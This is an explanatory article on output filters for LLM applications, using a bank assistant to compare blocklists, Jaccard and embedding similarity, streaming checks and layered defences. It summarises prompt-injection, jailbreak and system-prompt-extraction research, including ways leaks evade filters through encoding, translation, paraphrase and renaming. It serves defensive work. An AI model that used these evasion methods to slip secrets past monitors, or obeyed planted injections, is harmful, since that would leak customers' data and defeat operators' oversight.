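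*J* = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|.

The test reply and the past leak each have seven words, counting the card number as one, so each has five three-word shingles. They share four shingles and have six distinct ones between them, so *J* = 4/6, or about 0.67. A filter with a threshold of 0.5 would block the reply.

Comparing a response with every entry in this way is slow when the list is long. MinHash replaces each set with a short fingerprint. The program applies, say, 128 hash functions to every shingle in a text and keeps the smallest value from each function. For any one function, two texts have the same smallest value with probability *J*, because every shingle in the combined set is equally likely to have the smallest value, and the texts match only if that shingle is in both. The fraction of the 128 values that match is therefore an estimate of *J*. For the two replies, its standard error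 would be about 0.04.

The fingerprints also let the program skip most of the list. It can divide the 128 values into 32 groups of four and compare a response only with entries that agree on at least one whole group. An entry with *J* = 0.67 passes this test 99.9% of the time, and one with *J* = 0.2 only about 5% of the time.

Jaccard similarity works badly when the texts differ in length. If a 500-word response contains a 50-word entry in full, *J* is only about 0.1, because most of the shingles come from the rest of the response. To correct for this, the filter can cut the response into pieces about as long as the entries, or measure the share of the entry's shingles that appear in the response.

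### Embedding similarity

All the methods so far need shared characters or words. An embedding model instead turns a text into a list of numbers, or vector, so that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|).

For the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers. Many tools use the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine and runs from 0 (same direction) to 2 (opposite directions). Arize's filter cuts each stored example into chunks and reports a match if a message is within 0.2 of any chunk, unless the developer sets another threshold.

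Galinkin and Sablotny (2025), in *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings*, tested this kind of lookup on prompts. They stored both jailbreaks and ordinary prompts as vectors and gave each new prompt the label of its nearest neighbour. The method missed 12.0% of jailbreaks and flagged 3.1% of ordinary prompts. Cosine similarity worked much better than straight-line distance, probably because the vectors differed in length. The two measures rank neighbours identically when all vectors have the same length.

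They also trained a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, on vectors from another embedding model. It flagged only 0.9% of ordinary prompts but missed 21.9% of jailbreaks, so the better choice depends on whether false alarms or missed jailbreaks do more harm. A blocklist would probably flag more harmless text than the nearest-neighbour lookup did, because it contains no ordinary examples that harmless text could match more closely.

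Pingua et al. (2024), in *Mitigating adversarial manipulation in LLMs*, report better results from a store of 666 jailbreak prompts and 390 harmful questions. Their filter flagged 188 of 190 harmful questions and 3 of 50 harmless ones. However, the test questions and the stored ones come from the same earlier research project, so the result may partly reflect matches with text already in the store. Their embedding model also cuts off its input after 384 tokens, or about 280 words. A filter that passes a long response to such a model in one piece will miss a leak near the end.

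Embeddings are a poor way to recognise particular numbers. The test reply and the past leak mean almost the same thing, so their vectors are probably very close, although only one of the card numbers belongs to a customer.

The table compares the test reply with a real leak that uses new wording, "We have your card down as" followed by a customer's number. For the three methods that compare wording or meaning, the list contains the past leak.

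| Method | Test number, familiar wording | Customer's number, new wording |
|---|---|---|
| Card pattern and Luhn check | Block | Block |
| Pattern, Luhn check and lookup | Release | Block |
| Six-word overlap | Block | Release |
| Jaccard similarity above 0.5 | Block | Release |
| Embedding similarity | Probably block | Probably block |

Only the lookup gets both right. For protected data in a fixed format, the bank should store the data itself, not the sentences it leaked in. The looser methods are more useful for scams and abuse, which may have no fixed string to look up.

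### Streaming

If an application shows a response while the model is still producing it, the choice of method determines how much text the application has to hold back. If the longest entry has *L* characters, exact search requires holding back at most *L* − 1, because earlier characters can't be part of an unfinished match. The card number has 19 characters with its spaces, so the application holds back at most 18.

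The delay before text is released is usually much shorter with Aho–Corasick than with a Bloom filter, because the current position in the tree shows how many of the latest characters could be the start of an entry. If the list contains card numbers, the words "The card number on file is" don't match the start of any entry, so the filter releases them immediately. If the response then continues with 41111 and no customer's number starts with those digits, the filter can release the held digits when the fifth one arrives. A Bloom filter doesn't store the beginnings of entries, so it has to wait for the complete number.

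*Withholding the Completing Chunk* (Frost, 2026) describes a filter whose patterns can match text of unlimited length. A pattern might, for example, match two words on the same line with any amount of text between them, so holding back a fixed number of characters is not enough. The filter tracks how much of each pattern has matched across chunks of text and checks each chunk before releasing it. Each rule consists of two patterns. When a chunk completes the second pattern, the filter withholds that chunk and ends the response.

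This prevents the user from receiving the whole match, but the user can still receive the beginning of it. If a card number arrives in two chunks and the first has twelve digits, the user sees those twelve. For card numbers, holding back every digit that could belong to an entry on the list is safer.

Chunks also make it hard to tell where a word or number ends. A pattern for the whole word "cat" matches when a chunk ends in "cat", even if the next chunk begins with "s". Similarly, eight digits at the end of a chunk may be an account number or the first half of a card number. Frost's filter blocks based on the text it has so far. Waiting for one more character would show whether the word or number continues, but would cause a slight delay.

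The simpler alternative is to search the whole response again each time a chunk arrives. For a response of 16,384 characters in chunks of 64, this took 96.6 milliseconds, compared with 30.2 for Frost's method. With chunks of 512 characters, the full search was faster, at 12.4 milliseconds compared with 29.4. Frost's method made the same decisions as a full search in 101,653 test cases. These tests show that the matching is correct, but they didn't measure how much harmful text the rules would catch.

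Jaccard and embedding similarity normally need the complete response, though an application can apply them to one sentence at a time. *SentGuard* (2026) gives formulas for the delay. SentGuard is a trained classifier, but the same arithmetic applies to any check of this kind. Let the response have *N* tokens in *M* sentences, let the model produce *v* tokens per second, and let each check take *D* seconds. The total time is then

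- *N*/*v* + *D* if the filter checks the whole response at the end
- *N*/*v* + *MD* if the model pauses for a check after every sentence
- *N*/*v* + (*M* − 1) × max(0, *D* − *N*/(*Mv*)) + *D* if the filter checks each sentence while the model produces the next.

An average response in SentGuard's tests had 160 tokens in 16 short pieces, and each check took 36 milliseconds. At 50 tokens per second, the first and third methods would both finish after 3.24 seconds and the second after 3.78. The third method would show the user the first piece after about a quarter of a second, whereas the first would show nothing until the end. However, with the third method the filter can miss a match that spans two sentences.

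Some applications show tokens before the check has finished. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) measures the risk by dividing the time a check takes by the time the model takes per token. If the ratio is below 1, the decision arrives before the next token goes out. Between 1 and 2, about one extra token gets through. That hardly matters for an insult, but one token can contain several digits of an account number.

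When an agent calls a tool, the application can't run the command until it is complete, so the filter can check the whole command first.

### What happens after a match

The safest action is to block the response and show a standard message instead, but the user then loses the whole answer, including the harmless parts. *PerceptFence* (2026), which describes a design for assistants that watch a user's shared screen, shows how severe this loss can be. The design's output filter combines a list of forbidden text fragments with patterns for indirect references to the same material. When this filter ran without the design's other protections, it blocked all output on the sensitive test cases and produced none of the intended results.

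Redaction works when a card number is the only problem in a reply, but it doesn't work when the whole reply is a scam. If the filter deletes the web address from the fake message to Priya, the message still says that the bank has paused her card. Redaction can also break a tool call, for example by removing the account number from a payment order, so blocking is better there.

Sometimes the application can keep the data away from the model. FINOS suggests replacing a user's email address with a generic one before the prompt reaches the model and putting the real one back in the answer. If the output filter runs before the real address is put back, it can treat any real address in the response as suspicious.

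A third option is to have the model try again. Arize's filter can do this, as can the one by Pingua et al., which first changes the system prompt if a classifier has labelled the answer toxic. *PLLuM* (2025), a report on a family of Polish language models, lists among its responses to harmful content blocking, correction and prompting the model again.

Generating another response takes time and may not work. Ippolito and colleagues point out that if a model assigns a very high probability to a forbidden string, it may never produce anything else. If each attempt independently has a 90% chance of containing the string, all five of five attempts will fail about 59% of the time. A model that always chooses the most probable token will give the same answer every time.

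Retrying after a match is a more serious problem when an attack caused the match. Suppose each attempt has an 80% chance of leaking a secret in plain form, which the filter catches, a 5% chance of leaking it in a disguised form that the filter misses, and a 15% chance of being harmless. If the application stops after one attempt, the secret leaks 5% of the time. If it retries until a response passes, the secret leaks 25% of the time, because one in four passing responses is a disguised leak. The application should therefore allow few attempts and, before retrying, remove the retrieved document that might contain the injection.

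Human review is best for uncertain matches. The framework in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots* automatically blocks a response that closely resembles the system prompt. It sends a response to a reviewer if the response only departs from the assistant's usual style, or if the input filter had already marked the prompt as suspicious. Reviewers are slow and expensive. The hypothetical filter used earlier to explain recall flagged 179 of 10,000 responses. Checking them at two minutes each would take about six hours, which is too long for a customer waiting in a chat but may be acceptable for an email or a large payment.

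## Why checking responses can stop attacks that input filters missed

Before a response reaches the blocklist, an input filter has usually checked the prompt, and the model has had a chance to refuse. A further check is worth adding only if it catches attacks that got past both. Deep and colleagues argue that a check on responses can do this because its task is easier. It only has to recognise the secrets, while an input filter has to recognise attacks, which can take any wording.

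### The argument from finite values

The argument's four premises hold fairly well for a bank's account numbers, but two of them fail for a list of past malicious responses.

| Premise | Account numbers | Past malicious responses |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker can word an attack in endless ways | Holds | Holds |
| The texts to block are finite and known | Holds if the list is up to date | Fails, because the model can word a harmful answer in new ways |
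| A successful attack has to make one of those texts appear | Holds for most thefts of a number | Fails, because a new scam needs none of the old wording |
| No instruction can change how the comparison works | Holds | Holds for exact matching |

There is good evidence that an injection's wording affects whether it works. Rahman and Kim (2026), in *The Framing Gap*, wrote five versions of one injection, each trying to make an AI agent send a secret to an outside address. Against GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, success rates ranged from 0% to 100% across the versions. An attacker who tried three of the five at random would have succeeded at least once about 96% of the time. Rewording can also get attacks past input filters. In one of Deep and colleagues' campaigns, the defence blocked a request that called the secret text by its usual name, so the attacker used a different name and got part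 of the text.

A bank with a million accounts has only a million account numbers to look for in responses, however many ways there are to ask for them. But a model can write each number in more than one form, so a filter that looks for only one form of each can miss the others.

An attacker can sometimes learn about a secret even if it never appears in a response. Deep and colleagues' attacker got some information from how the model's refusals changed with the question. An attacker who wants a payment or a job interview doesn't need to learn a secret.

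The filter compares the response with the list using ordinary code, so if both contain 41117302, they match regardless of what the attacker told the model. However, the attacker may be able to get the model to disguise the number. If a second language model does the filtering instead, the attacker may be able to manipulate that model too.

### A test with an evolving attacker

Deep and colleagues tested these ideas on Gemini 2.5 Pro with its safety filters switched off. The system prompt contained three secrets (an authentication token, a database ID and an escalation code), five general instructions and a name for the assistant. The attacker was a separate system running on the same model. It treated the prompt as likely to contain credentials but had no details of them.

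The attacker sent ten attacks per round for up to 500 rounds. After each round, a program scored the responses. The attacker then rewrote the five best attacks, looked for patterns in how the defence had reacted and tried strategies from a library of more than 40. A response scored 0.30 for each secret it contained, 0.10 for the assistant's name and 0.05 for each run of at least seven words from the system prompt. Any score above zero counted as a leak, and a score of 0.9, the total for revealing all three secrets, counted as critical.

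There were nine configurations:

- no protection
- a rule in the system prompt against revealing credentials
- tags around the user's text, with an instruction to treat it as data
- a ranking that put the system prompt above the user's text
- security rules at both the start and the end of the prompt
- input sanitisation, which used search patterns and then a language-model classifier
- an output filter that blocked any response containing part of the system prompt
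- all of these defences together
- all of them except the output filter.

The unprotected model leaked its whole system prompt by round 9. Input sanitisation was the first defence to allow a critical leak, at round 39, after about 390 attacks. The four defences that relied on the model obeying instructions followed at rounds 49, 84, 247 and 277. Each defence leaked almost nothing for a long time and then nearly everything in a single round, so a short test could have been badly misleading. For example, the configuration with security rules at both ends had a worst leak score of 0.05 after 25 rounds, but had leaked at 0.95 by round 277.

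The output filter recorded no leaks in 500 rounds, either alone or combined with all the other defences. Deep and colleagues then ran three campaigns of 500 rounds for each configuration, again with no leaks. They report 15,000 attacks in total, although six campaigns of 5,000 attacks would make 30,000.

Without the output filter, the combined defence leaked something in 23 of 5,000 attacks, and the highest score was 0.10. A single secret scores 0.30, so none of the 23 responses contained one in plain form; they contained at most the assistant's name or a couple of phrases from the instructions. The other defences had each failed alone, but together they kept the secrets out of the responses for 500 rounds. The output filter's measured benefit in this comparison was therefore to stop minor leaks.

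### How much the zero proves

The scorer and the filter both detected secrets by substring search, so the filter had already blocked any response that the scorer would have counted as a leak. If the model had disguised a secret, the filter would have released it and the scorer would have recorded no leak. Deep and colleagues concede that their matching misses paraphrased and encoded leaks. Rahman and Kim also recorded zero leaks with their own output guard, a result they describe as "the definition restated" because the guard blocked exactly what their test counted as a leak.

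The scoring also affected what the attacker learned, because the attacker kept the attacks with the highest scores and a disguised secret scored zero. If it had found a request that got a disguised secret past the filter, the score would not have led it to keep that request. A human attacker would have noticed the secret and used the trick again.

The number of attacks also makes the test look larger than it was. Attacks in the same campaign descend from one another, so 5,000 of them are not 5,000 independent trials. If each campaign counts as one trial, the stress test had six. A defence that fails in 39% of campaigns would still survive six in a row about 5% of the time.

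The lead authors work for Swept AI, which sells AI security testing, and the paper recommends the company's product by name. Swept AI benefits if readers conclude that most defences fail and need testing, though that doesn't make the results wrong.

Two earlier contests had tested output filtering against human attackers who could adapt to it, although Deep and colleagues write that nobody had done this before. Both contests counted a leak in any form. In *Gandalf the Red*, Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues (2025) analysed an online game run by the security company Lakera, in which players try to get a password out of a model. A player wins a level by entering the password, so it doesn't matter how the model revealed it. One level used a substring check on prompts and responses, and everyone who played the final level had already beaten that check. The final level combined it with a language-model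 checker and a stronger system prompt, and between 2.9% and 6.4% of its players still won, depending on the model's task.

*Dataset and Lessons Learned from the 2024 SaTML LLM Capture-the-Flag Competition* (Debenedetti, Rando and colleagues, 2024) describes the other contest, held at a conference on machine-learning security. Teams protected a secret with a system prompt and, if they wished, their own output filters, and other teams tried to guess it. Only 4% of 137,063 chats succeeded, but attackers broke all 44 defences at least once.

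In Deep and colleagues' experiment, attackers found wordings that got past the input check and made the model reveal its secrets verbatim. An output filter with those secrets on its blocklist will stop such responses. The experiment can't show how often an attacker who knows about the filter would get a secret out in another form.

### An input check that was told what to look for

Rahman and Kim's results weaken the claim that checking inputs is harder than checking responses. They gave an agent a fake secret and had it summarise a web page that an attacker controlled. GPT-4o ignored ten kinds of openly worded injection. But it leaked the secret in 40% of trials when the page presented sending it as a routine technical step or made the attacker's address look trustworthy.

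The researchers then gave the pages to a separate detector, the smaller model GPT-4o mini, which was used only to decide whether a page contained an instruction to disclose, log, sign, encode or transmit a secret. It flagged all 80 reworded injections and none of the clean pages. It also flagged all 30 pages that asked for the secret in encodings chosen to defeat the researchers' output guard. At least one of those encodings did defeat the guard.

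The detector looked for any instruction on the page that would get the agent to do something with the secret, so it didn't need a list of attack phrases. An attacker can reword that instruction endlessly, but it still has to get the agent to act on the secret, so input filters also have something fairly stable to check.

Rahman and Kim call 100% an upper bound because they wrote the detector's instructions for this kind of attack. They didn't test attackers who try to hide the injection from the detector, and they cite other work in which such attackers succeed. Other harmless pages could also be harder to judge than the clean ones they tested. For example, a bank's guide for developers might legitimately tell readers to sign each request with a secret key.

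The wording of the instructions may matter more than having a separate model. When Rahman and Kim gave the agent itself a similar list of forbidden behaviours and told it not to send the secret "in any form", leaks fell from 31.9% to none in 120 trials. Without those three words, the leak rate was 48.8%. A detector could be just as sensitive to the wording of its instructions.

### Why the two checks miss different attacks

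Suppose a customer of the bank forwards an email with a hidden instruction to reveal an account number. If the instruction is phrased so oddly that the input detector classifies it as ordinary text, the blocklist will still catch the number as long as the model writes it in plain digits. An openly worded instruction that asks for the number in an unusual encoding will probably be caught by the detector, though the blocklist may miss the encoded number. The attack succeeds if the detector misses the instruction and the blocklist misses the encoded number.

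The blocklist can also catch leaks that involve no attack. If a software fault gives the model another customer's record and the model quotes the account number from it, an input filter has no malicious instruction to detect.

Evading one check can make the other harder to evade. Asking the model to encode the number helps get the number past the blocklist, but it also adds another suspicious instruction that the input detector can flag. All 30 of Rahman and Kim's encoding pages contained such a request, and the detector flagged every one. An attacker who knows about both checks has to find wording that looks innocent and still makes the model disguise the number.

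This advantage depends on the input filter reading everything the model reads. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI (2026)* gives an example with invented figures. In it, an input classifier that can't see retrieved documents lowers the success rate of indirect injections only from 80% to 76%, and adding an output filter lowers it to 42%.

### Commercial filters compared

Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* compares input and output filters on three unnamed cloud platforms. The tests took place before 10 March 2025, so the products have probably changed. Unit 42's parent company sells AI security products, and the article advertises them.

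The researchers used the same language model on all three platforms and set every filter to its strictest level. They sent 1,000 harmless prompts and 123 jailbreaks that had worked on a model before. One experiment used only the input filters, and another used only the output filters. With the input filters off, the model itself refused 109 of the 123 jailbreaks, which left 14 harmful responses for each output filter to catch.

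| | Platform 1 | Platform 2 | Platform 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak prompts blocked by input filter (of 123) | 65 | 112 | 114 |
| Harmful responses with only the input filter on | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Harmful responses blocked by output filter (of 14) | 9 | 13 | 8 |
| Harmful responses with only the output filter on | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Harmless prompts blocked by input filter (of 1,000) | 1 | 6 | 131 |
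| Harmless responses blocked by output filter (of 1,000) | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The counts for Platform 1 don't quite add up. The article gives 65 blocked prompts and 51 missed ones, seven short of 123.

The number of harmful responses that remain is a fairer measure of a filter than the number of prompts or responses it blocks. Platform 2's input filter blocked 112 prompts and its output filter blocked 13 responses, but the model would have refused most of the jailbreaks anyway, and a refusal leaves the output filter nothing to block. Judged by remaining harmful responses, the input filters did as well as the output filters on Platform 1 and better on the other two. On Platform 3, the input filter also blocked 13.1% of harmless prompts, many of them mathematics questions, while the output filter blocked no harmless responses.

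The output filters Unit 42 tested missed between 1 and 6 of 14 harmful responses (7% to 43%), a sample too small for precise rates. The filters were meant to catch forbidden text such as hacking instructions, which can be worded in too many ways to list. The results are therefore more relevant to lists of past malicious responses than to lists of account numbers. However, the filters were general commercial products, and Unit 42 did not test a blocklist of past responses.

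### When miss rates can be multiplied

If an input filter misses 10% of attacks and an output filter misses 10%, it is tempting to conclude that only 1% get past both. That is correct only if the misses are independent, meaning that the output filter is no more likely to miss an attack when the input filter has missed it. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula for two checks tested on the same attacks. If the miss rates are *m*₁ and *m*₂, and *ρ* is the correlation between the misses, the share of attacks that both checks miss is

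*m*₁*m*₂ + *ρ*√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂)).

If the input filter and the output check each miss 10% of attacks, 1% of attacks get past both when the correlation between their misses, *ρ*, is 0. This share rises to 3.7% when *ρ* = 0.3 and to 10% when *ρ* = 1, where the output check stops no additional attacks because it misses the same ones as the input filter.

A developer can test the output filter only on attacks that the input filter missed, as Chang and colleagues did with their response check. The share of all attacks that gets past both filters is then the input filter's miss rate times the output filter's miss rate on those attacks. This holds even if the two filters' misses are correlated, so the developer doesn't need to estimate the correlation.

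*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how much independence matters for checks on commands that AI agents might run. The test set contained 560 commands that a check should block. A set of 174 search patterns missed 13.4% of them, and a language model acting as a judge missed 10.5%. If those misses were independent, 1.4% of the commands would get past both checks, and 1.3% did. For two language-model judges that each missed 10.5%, independence would predict 1.1% getting past both, but 5.2% did, which is a correlation of about 0.43 by the formula above.

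This is encouraging for blocklists because it suggests that string matching and language models fail on different cases. However, the 1.3% comes from only seven commands, so the true rate could plausibly be between 0.5% and 2.6%. Yang found no sign that the failures are correlated but did not establish that they are independent. Both checks also read the proposed command, so the experiment compared two output checks rather than an input filter with an output filter.

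A check's accuracy when used alone may not show how much it adds to other checks, so a blocklist with poor recall can still be worth having if it catches cases they miss. Yang added patterns for cloud services to the rule set, which cut its miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, counting referrals to a human reviewer as misses. But when added to panels of three judges, the improved rule set caught no more of the commands the panels had missed than the original did. A simple blocklist of 50 patterns missed 85.7% of dangerous commands when used alone, yet it caught two or three of the 19 to 32 commands that each panel had let through.

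Engineers have long known that separate safeguards tend to fail together. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, write that claims of independent failure are "rarely (if ever) correct", but that using different safeguards usually still helps. They recommend making each layer especially strong against the threats most likely to get through the others. For a bank, this would mean testing the input detector on requests to encode or disguise data, because a blocklist is bad at catching such data in the response.

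Input and output filters can have the same weakness even if they share no code. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives the example of input and output classifiers that both fail on Telugu written in Latin letters. A list of account numbers doesn't have that weakness, because the digits are usually the same in any language.

The way researchers collect attacks can also exaggerate the differences between filters. Pfister and colleagues took the last prompt from each game session and sent it to three defences: the substring check, the language-model checker and the stronger system prompt. Only 14.5% of the prompts failed against all three, which they take as a sign that the defences catch different attacks. But the last prompt is often the one that won the level, and players had designed many of these prompts to beat one of the three defences, so we should expect few to fail against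 all of them.

The combined miss rate is even harder to predict when the attacker adapts. An attack that defeats one safeguard may fail against another, but someone attacking a real system looks for a single prompt that passes them all, so testing each safeguard separately doesn't show how the whole system will perform. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked seven jailbreak safeguards on two older open models, then combined the results of separate tests to predict how many attacks would succeed against the assembled system. The prediction was too low wherever they had enough data to tell.

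If 1% of attempts get past both filters and each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success. A blocklist can help stop a persistent attacker even when it misses the final attack, because earlier attempts may have triggered it. Pfister and colleagues calculated that, with the combined defence, ending a game session after three blocked messages would have stopped 75% of the attacks that none of the three defences caught individually. The bank could apply this rule to blocklist matches, counting them by document as well as by customer, as it would with refusals.

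## Listed text that appears in a changed form

Suppose an attacker gets the bank's assistant to reveal account number 41117302, which is on the blocklist. Exact matching stops the response if it contains 41117302, but not if the model writes 4111-7302, spells out the digits as words or encodes the number in Base64 as NDExMTczMDI=. The attacker can recover the number from any of these forms.

A sentence can change in more ways than a number. Say the list also protects a rule from the system prompt, "Refunds above £500 need a manager's approval." The model could give the rule away after changing

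- its formatting, with capital letters, doubled spaces or missing punctuation
- its encoding, by writing it in Base64 or a simple cipher
- its language: "Les remboursements de plus de 500 £ exigent l'accord d'un responsable"
- its wording: "Staff can refund up to £500 themselves, but anything larger goes to a manager."

The table is a rough guide to which methods would still recognise the rule.

| Change | Exact match | Exact match after normalisation | Shared runs of words | Embedding similarity | Second model as judge |
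|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | No | If the developer foresaw the change | Usually | Usually | Usually |
| Encoding | No | If the decoder knows the encoding | No | No | If the judge can read the encoding |
| Translation | No | No | No | Depends on the embedding model | Usually |
| Paraphrase | No | No | Only if a phrase survives | Usually | Usually |

Translation and paraphrase usually leave the digits of an account number unchanged, so the filter can still match them. If the model writes the number in words, the filter can recognise it only by converting number words to digits, and it must be able to do this in every language the model can write.

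### Small changes that nobody asked for

A filter can miss listed text even when no one tries to disguise it. In 2022, Ippolito and colleagues tested GitHub's Copilot with its filter for public code switched on. They gave it the beginnings of passages that occur many times in a public dataset, and it continued some of them almost word for word. The filter missed these copies because they differed from the originals in capitalization or spacing, or contained small errors.

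According to GitHub's *Preview* (2022), the filter ignored whitespace, so spacing should have made no difference. But Ippolito and colleagues suspect that the model had replaced tabs with spaces and that the filter treated them differently. A developer who relies on a normalisation rule therefore needs to test it on real output.

They also got a well-known function from a computer game past the filter. When they typed its opening lines as published, Copilot stopped before completing the function. When they changed the style of those lines, for example by giving the variables French names, Copilot completed the function in the changed style and the filter did not block it. Such a prompt contains no instruction to hide anything, so an input detector that looks for requests to encode or disguise data would probably not flag it.

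The MemFree filter let through copies in which only a few tokens had changed. Many of these were lists of numbers. This matters for a bank because if a model gets one digit of an eight-digit account number wrong, an attacker who suspects this has only 72 candidates to try (eight positions with nine other digits each).

Near-copies are also common when no filter is running. Ippolito and colleagues counted a passage as a near-copy if it scored above 0.75 on BLEU, which measures shared runs of words on a scale from 0 to 1. In the worst case, including near-copies doubled the number of memorised passages they found, so a filter for exact copies would have missed about half of them.

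Copilot's filter has changed since then. GitHub now says it compares each suggestion and about 150 characters of surrounding code with public code, and hides the suggestion if there is a match "or a near match". GitHub doesn't define a near match, and nobody seems to have published a retest of the 2022 evasions. The looser rule probably hides few suggestions, because GitHub says matches typically occur in less than one percent of them.

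GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026) explains that the check doesn't block matching code in Copilot's coding agent, which works on its own in the background. The agent highlights the matching code in its logs instead, even if the user has chosen to block matches.

A long blocklist entry can fail to match a response that contains most of its text. *Black-Box Skill Stealing Attack from Proprietary LLM Agents* (2026) tested attacks on skills, which are files of instructions that an agent loads for particular kinds of task. The researchers tried 12 types of request on another coding agent, OpenAI's Codex, and checked whether each response contained the whole protected file. None of the scored responses did, even after the researchers standardised capitals, spacing and character variants. Yet a judge model estimated that between 69% and 99% of the content had leaked,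 depending on the type of request. The researchers mostly attribute the failed matches to stray encoding errors in Codex's output.

A blocklist that held the file as one entry would have missed all of those responses. Splitting the file into short entries fixes this, because a stray character then prevents a match only on the entry it falls in.

### Encodings

Rahman and Kim measured what happens when an attacker tells the model to disguise a secret in its output. They used GPT-4o, the fake secret and the attacker's web page from their other experiments, but changed the page's instructions to request the secret in different forms, and ran 20 trials for each form.

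The researchers compared two guards on outgoing messages. One searched for the secret as a plain substring. The other removed separators and undid reversal, Base64 and hexadecimal (a way of writing data with sixteen symbols) before searching. They then tried three encodings that the decoding guard was not written to handle. The table shows how often the secret leaked.

| Form of the secret | No guard | Substring guard | Decoding guard |
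|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Reversed | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Hexadecimal | 75% | 75% | 0% |
| Base64 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Hyphens between characters | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Spaces between characters | 25% | 25% | 0% |
| **Average of these six** | **56.7%** | **50.0%** | **0%** |
| ROT13 (each letter moved 13 places) | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Caesar cipher (each letter moved 3 places) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
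| Base32 (a relative of Base64) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| **Average of these three** | **33.3%** | **33.3%** | **33.3%** |

The substring guard cut the leak rate on plain requests from 40% to zero. It stopped no leaks in the five disguised forms, where the average rate stayed at 60%. The overall fall from 56.7% to 50.0% therefore depends on the share of plain requests in the test.

The decoding guard's 0% on the first six forms is equally a product of the test's design. Rahman and Kim chose the forms, wrote code to reverse them and then tested the code on the same forms. If the code works and the model encodes the secret correctly, the guard must find it every time. The result confirms that the decoder has no obvious bugs, but it doesn't measure how many other encodings would get through, because the test contained none.

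The three held-out encodings are a fairer test, but one leaked every time and the other two never did. A different choice of three could have averaged 0% or 100%, so the 33.3% average is not an estimate of how often an unfamiliar encoding works. Rahman and Kim's 95% confidence interval of 22.7% to 45.9% treats the 60 trials as one pool, although the more important uncertainty is which encodings an attacker would pick.

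The two zeros also aren't evidence that the guard works, because those encodings leaked nothing without a guard either. When asked directly, GPT-4o applied the Caesar cipher correctly every time, so a better-worded page might well have made it leak the secret that way. The model failed all ten attempts at Base32, but a more capable model may not have this difficulty.

The secret in this experiment was a made-up token of letters and digits. ROT13 changes only letters, so it would hide a password but leave an account number readable. Reversal, hexadecimal and Base64 hide both, and an attacker can easily find a cipher that substitutes digits too.

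Adding ROT13 to the decoder takes a line of code, but the attacker can switch to a different encoding or combine two. If the filter has ten decoders and tries every sequence of up to three, it must search up to 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,110 versions of each response, and an attacker can still get past it by using a sequence it doesn't try.

Each extra version can also produce false matches. Reading an eight-digit order reference backwards as well as forwards raises its chance of matching one of the bank's million account numbers from 1% to about 2%, and ten different readings would raise it to almost 10%. Rahman and Kim's experiment could not measure this increase in false matches. They point out that their token would never occur in harmless text, so a low false positive rate was almost guaranteed.

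Storing encoded copies of each entry would avoid some decoding but make the list longer. Base64 alone would require three copies of every account number, because it encodes characters in groups of three and the encoded text depends on where in a group the number starts.

A developer can also flag any text that looks encoded, regardless of what it decodes to. The bank's assistant rarely has a reason to send a customer a long string of Base64, so the application could hold such a response for review. The rule would wrongly flag web links that contain tracking codes, and it would be useless in a programming assistant, where encoded text is routine. It would also miss an account number written backwards, which looks like any other number.

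All of these checks rely on the secret being in one message. Rahman and Kim's agent took a single action per trial, so they could not test an attack that splits the secret across several messages. A filter that checks each message separately would probably miss such an attack.

### Translation and paraphrase

A decoder can reverse Base64 because each encoded text has exactly one original, but a translation or paraphrase could have come from many different sentences, so no decoder can reliably recover the original. Filters that compare wording can catch a translation or paraphrase only if some of the original words remain.

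*Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models* (Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito, 2023) introduced a filter that blocks any response sharing five consecutive words with the system prompt. The filter stopped attacks that asked for the prompt word for word, but not attacks that asked capable models to disguise it.

Jawad and Brunel (2025), in *PSM*, tested the same filter on three newer OpenAI models. They used 30 general task instructions and 30 synthetic system prompts for applications such as customer support. They took 59 extraction requests from an existing collection and also ran a second version of each that told the model to answer in another language. A judge model counted a leak if the response contained a paraphrase of the system prompt. The table gives the average share of attempts that succeeded.

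| Model and type of prompt | Ordinary request, no filter | Ordinary request, filter | Other language, no filter | Other language, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, applications | 42% | 18% | 35% | 32% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, applications | 59% | 3% | 59% | 48% |
| GPT-4o-mini, applications | 27% | 5% | 17% | 11% |
| GPT-5-mini, general tasks | 22% | 9% | 25% | 22% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, general tasks | 42% | 1% | 37% | 29% |
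| GPT-4o-mini, general tasks | 20% | 1% | 15% | 10% |

The filter removed 57% to 98% of the leaks from ordinary requests, but only 9% to 35% of the leaks from requests for a response in another language. It probably caught some of these leaks because the responses still contained a phrase in the original English.

The results for GPT-5-mini are more worrying because the filter did poorly even when nobody asked for a translation. On the application prompts without a filter, only 2% of ordinary attempts reproduced at least 90% of the prompt's words in order, but the judge counted 42% as leaks. For GPT-4.1-mini, the figures were 61% and 59%. GPT-5-mini apparently reworded the prompt without being asked, which left the filter little to match. If other models do the same, word overlap will miss many leaks even when attackers don't know about the filter.

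Jawad and Brunel tested system prompts, and their results apply better to recorded malicious responses than to customer records. An entry taken from an English scam message won't match the same scam in French. This can happen even if the attacker isn't trying to evade the blocklist, because the customer may have written to the bank in French. An entry for the scam's web address would still match.

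Jawad and Brunel's own defence did better than the filter on requests for output in another language, with leak rates of 1% to 9%. It adds a protective text, found by automated search, to the end of the system prompt. However, it relies on the model following that text, and the test used a fixed set of requests, whereas an adaptive attacker broke such defences in Deep and colleagues' experiment.

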